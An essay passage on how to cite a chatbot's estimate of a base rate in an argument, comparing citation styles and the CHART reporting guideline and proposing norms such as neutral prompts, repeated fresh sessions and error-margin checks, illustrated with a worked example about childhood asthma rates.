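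LessWrong's rules apply to wording more than to facts. Text that a model wrote or heavily edited must go in a labelled block. Text that a person wrote is exempt, even if it includes facts found with a model's help, so a member can write "about 8% of adults have this condition" without mentioning the chatbot that supplied the number. The site's earlier policy barred members from including information they hadn't verified. The announcement of the new rules quotes this requirement but doesn't list it among the new ones.

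Citation styles cover how to give credit, which is a different problem. The table compares the formats of the American Psychological Association (APA), the Modern Language Association (MLA) and the Chicago Manual of Style with CHART, a guideline for medical researchers who test chatbots.

| Rules | Model version | Date | Exact question | Record of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA | Optional | Yes | Not in the template | Link to the chat |
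| MLA | Recommended | Yes | Yes | Shareable link preferred |
| Chicago | Not in the current examples | Yes | In the text or the note | Link to the chat |
| CHART | Yes | Yes, with the place | Yes, every prompt | Every answer in full |

In September 2025, the APA dropped its requirement to name the model, according to VSE Library's *Update to GenAI citation rules according to APA*. The MLA now recommends naming it (*How do I cite generative AI in MLA style?*, 2026). For a base rate, the MLA's choice is better, because two models from the same company can differ greatly in accuracy. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* accepts a mention in the sentence for most writing and gives a pizza recipe as its example. That rule suits a recipe, because readers mainly need to know who wrote it, but readers of a prevalence figure need to know whether it is right.

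A correctly formatted citation can support a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten. University guides try to address this by adding a duty to check. Royal Roads University, for example, reminds students that they are responsible for verifying anything they take from generative AI.

None of the three citation formats has a field for the number of attempts, so someone can ask a chatbot ten times, cite the most convenient answer and still comply with all three formats. The cited figure will then tend to be too extreme, as it is when someone picks the highest result from many surveys.

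Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice. Fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of the queries, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. The resulting checklist, CHART, has 12 items divided into 39 parts. Under CHART, researchers should give the model's version and release date, all prompts and all answers, and state whether they used separate sessions. They should also define the ground truth and describe how any answers depart from it.

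Huo and colleagues wrote the checklist for research on chatbots, and its 39 boxes are too many for a forum post. It also assumes that the researchers have a ground truth, whereas a person in an argument who had one would cite it instead. The checklist covers web search only indirectly, as one of several ways developers can adapt a model. But the parts about versions, prompts, sessions and complete answers would suit anyone who quotes a model's estimate.

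### How analysts question human experts

Engineers and risk analysts have long needed figures that nobody has measured, such as the chance that a dam will fail, so they have developed formal procedures for getting estimates from experts. They first define the quantity precisely enough that someone could in principle measure it. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a widely used procedure, experts write down their own judgements before discussing them. They usually give the lowest and highest plausible values before a best guess, because a best guess given first can pull the other values towards it.

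Another established procedure, Roger Cooke's classical model, tests the experts by including some questions whose answers the analyst knows and they do not. Experts whose ranges on these questions are both narrow and well calibrated count for more in the final estimate.

Huo and colleagues used a related method, the Delphi survey, to decide which items belonged in the CHART checklist. In two rounds, 531 people rated the candidates and could see the first round's results before voting again. A panel of 48 then settled the remaining disagreements. Analysts also use the Delphi method to estimate quantities.

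Much of this also applies to models. A precise definition and a question that doesn't hint at the desired answer help a model as much as an expert. Test questions are useful for models too, because conformal adjustment of a model's ranges also relies on similar questions with known answers.

Estimates from five sessions with one model are less independent than estimates from five experts, because the sessions all draw on the same training while the experts have trained differently and seen different cases. A model also has no professional reputation to lose, and its explanation of an estimate may not describe how it arrived at the number. A careful procedure can therefore remove some avoidable errors from a model's estimate, but it cannot make several answers from one model equivalent to the judgments of a panel of experts.

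### Proposed norms

The rules below are proposals, and no organization has adopted them as a set. They are for anyone citing a model's estimate of a base rate in a serious argument. The word "judgement" marks the parts that no experiment supports.

1. Look for a published figure first. If there is one, read the source and cite that. About a third of the errors in Suzgun and colleagues' news audit came from pages on the right subject that gave different details, so a link alone is not enough.
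2. If there is no published figure, give the model's name and version, the date, and whether it searched the web. Claude Opus 4.5 was far more accurate than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in Hobor and colleagues' test, and search helped an older Cohere model with national statistics.
3. Quote the exact question, which should specify the definition, population, place and year. Calling the same area a "block group" instead of a "tract" lowered three OpenAI models' population estimates.
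4. Ask neutrally, without giving an opinion, suggesting a number or asking for one side of the argument. Some models moved towards a user's belief or a random number. The strongest resisted random numbers on well-known quantities, so with those models this norm is partly a precaution.
5. Ask in at least five fresh sessions, and report the lowest and highest answers. In the IMF's test, ChatGPT could repeat its earlier answers within a conversation. The number five is a judgement.
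6. Ask in separate sessions how many people do not have the property, subtract each answer from 100, and include the results in the spread. One small model's probabilities for a claim and its opposite added up to well over 100%, though stronger models did much better when the prompt contained the relevant information.
7. Treat the model's own range as probably too narrow. Every model's 95% ranges in Hobor and colleagues' test contained the true value less than half the time.
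8. State whether the conclusion would survive if the figure were wrong by a factor of two, or by more if the model has done worse on similar questions. The factor is a judgement, but large errors do happen. On American health percentages, the median answer in the same test was less than half the median true value.
9. Write "a model's estimate" next to the number, so that the label is still there when someone copies the sentence. This is a judgement.

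A factor of two makes no sense for a rate such as 80%, because doubling it gives 160%. For rates above 50%, the factor should apply to the share of people without the property. If that share is estimated at 20% but could be from 10% to 40%, the rate could be from 60% to 90%.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary, but it can't reveal an error that all the answers share. If *b* is the shared error, *s* is the typical variation between sessions and *n* is the number of sessions, then

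typical error of the average = √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

Suppose the true rate is 14%, while the model's answers centre on 8% and typically vary by one percentage point. A single answer will typically be off by 6.1 points, and the average of ten by 6.0. The ten answers would run from roughly 6.5% to 9.5%, so they would look consistent even though the true rate is well outside that range. This fits Zou and Liu's finding that averaging repeated answers did not help.

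Asking other models helps less than it seems to. If *n* equally accurate models have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent models. At a correlation of 0.93, the lowest that Zou and Liu found between two companies' models, two models are worth 1.04 independent ones, and ten are worth 1.07. Zou and Liu did not ask about base rates, for which the correlation could be lower, but nobody should assume that three chatbots amount to three witnesses.

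Wide disagreement between a model's answers to the same question is a reason to distrust its estimate. If a model answers 4% in one session and 20% in another, at least one answer must be off by eight percentage points or more. The spread is therefore best treated as a minimum for the uncertainty, and a narrow spread is only a small reason to trust the estimate.

### From "the AI says 8%" to a citation

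Suppose a parent wants the local school to train more staff to handle asthma attacks, and posts, "The AI says 8% of kids here have asthma." (The figure is invented.) Readers can't tell which model this was, whether it searched the web, which ages count as "kids", or whether the 8% includes children who have outgrown asthma.

The parent first looks for a source. The state health department has a statewide rate, but it covers everyone under 18 who has ever been diagnosed with asthma. If that were close enough for the argument, the parent could cite it, describe the mismatch and stop. But the parent wants the number of schoolchildren who have asthma now, and finds no figure for the town.

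The parent therefore writes a full question: "In 2025, what percentage of children aged 5 to 17 living in this town had current asthma diagnosed by a doctor?" The real question would name the town and state. In a second version, the parent asks what percentage did not have it. The parent turns off web search and any memory of earlier chats, then asks each version in five new sessions.

| Question | Five answers | Implied rate of asthma |
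|---|---|---|
| Had asthma | 7%, 8%, 8%, 9%, 11% | 7% to 11% |
| Did not have asthma | 88%, 90%, 90%, 91%, 91% | 9% to 12% |

The averages are 8.6% and 90.0%, which add up to 98.6%, so the two versions nearly agree. The median of the ten implied rates is 9%. In one session the model also gave a range of 8% to 10%, but three of its ten answers fall outside it.

The next step is to check whether the argument still holds if 9% is wrong by a factor of two. In a school of 400 pupils, 9% is 36 children, so an error that size would put the true number as low as 18 or as high as 72. The argument for training staff still holds, since even 18 children with asthma would be reason enough. But the estimate can't support a claim that asthma is rarer in this town than in the next one, where a survey found 11%, because the true rate could easily be above 11%.

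The parent can now post something like this:

> I couldn't find a published figure for our town. A model's estimate is that about 9% of children aged 5 to 17 here had current, doctor-diagnosed asthma in 2025. I used Model X 2.1 without web search on 3 December 2026. I ran ten separate chats, and in five of them I asked how many children did not have asthma. The answers implied rates from 7% to 12%, and the true figure could be outside that range. Even at half the estimate, a school of 400 would have about 18 children with asthma. The questions and full answers are in the linked file.

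This is much longer than the original sentence but still quick to read, and it gives a parent who disagrees something specific to dispute. They might object that the model doesn't know the town, that the definition leaves out undiagnosed children, or that 18 children would not justify the cost.

### What an opponent can fairly ask for

An opponent can ask for any listed item the poster left out, especially the exact question and all the answers, including any the poster didn't like. They can also run the same question themselves. If they get 15%, that answer belongs in the spread with the 9% and doesn't refute or replace it. Two people who expect to disagree could agree on the wording before either asks the model, so that neither can change the question after seeing the answer.

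It is also fair to ask for the source when someone writes "studies show" but turns out to have used a chatbot. If the conclusion depends on the exact figure, and the only support is a model's estimate, an opponent can reasonably decline to accept the figure until somebody finds a measurement, without having to prove it wrong. Under a similar rule on Wikipedia's information page, anyone who adds AI text must show that it meets the site's standards.

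It is unfair for an opponent to demand a survey that nobody has conducted while relying on their own impression of how common asthma is. A number also isn't false just because it came from a model. An opponent who replies with a different chatbot's figure should make the same disclosures, and a published figure that covers the right group and year should normally override both models' estimates.

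### Is this more work than finding a source?

The first norm is to look for a published rate and stop if there is one. This often takes less time than ten short chats and a written record, which might take a quarter of an hour. Anyone who objects that nobody will do all that for an argument on the internet is right when a published figure exists. The other eight norms apply when the search has failed. The alternatives then are to conduct a survey, use a rate for some other group, or make the argument without a number, which is often possible.

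The effort put into checking an estimate can also depend on the stakes. In a passing remark, "a chatbot guessed about 9%, and I haven't checked" is honest and takes no extra time. Someone who wants a school to spend money, or who accuses a group of people of something, should do more to check the figure. If they don't think the argument is worth fifteen minutes of checking, they can probably make it without a percentage.

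Nobody has tested whether such norms would improve arguments. Huo and colleagues point out that the reporting of studies has improved after earlier guidelines of this kind, but journal editors can send back a paper with missing details. On a forum, moderators and other members would have to ask for the exact question often enough that people began to include it.
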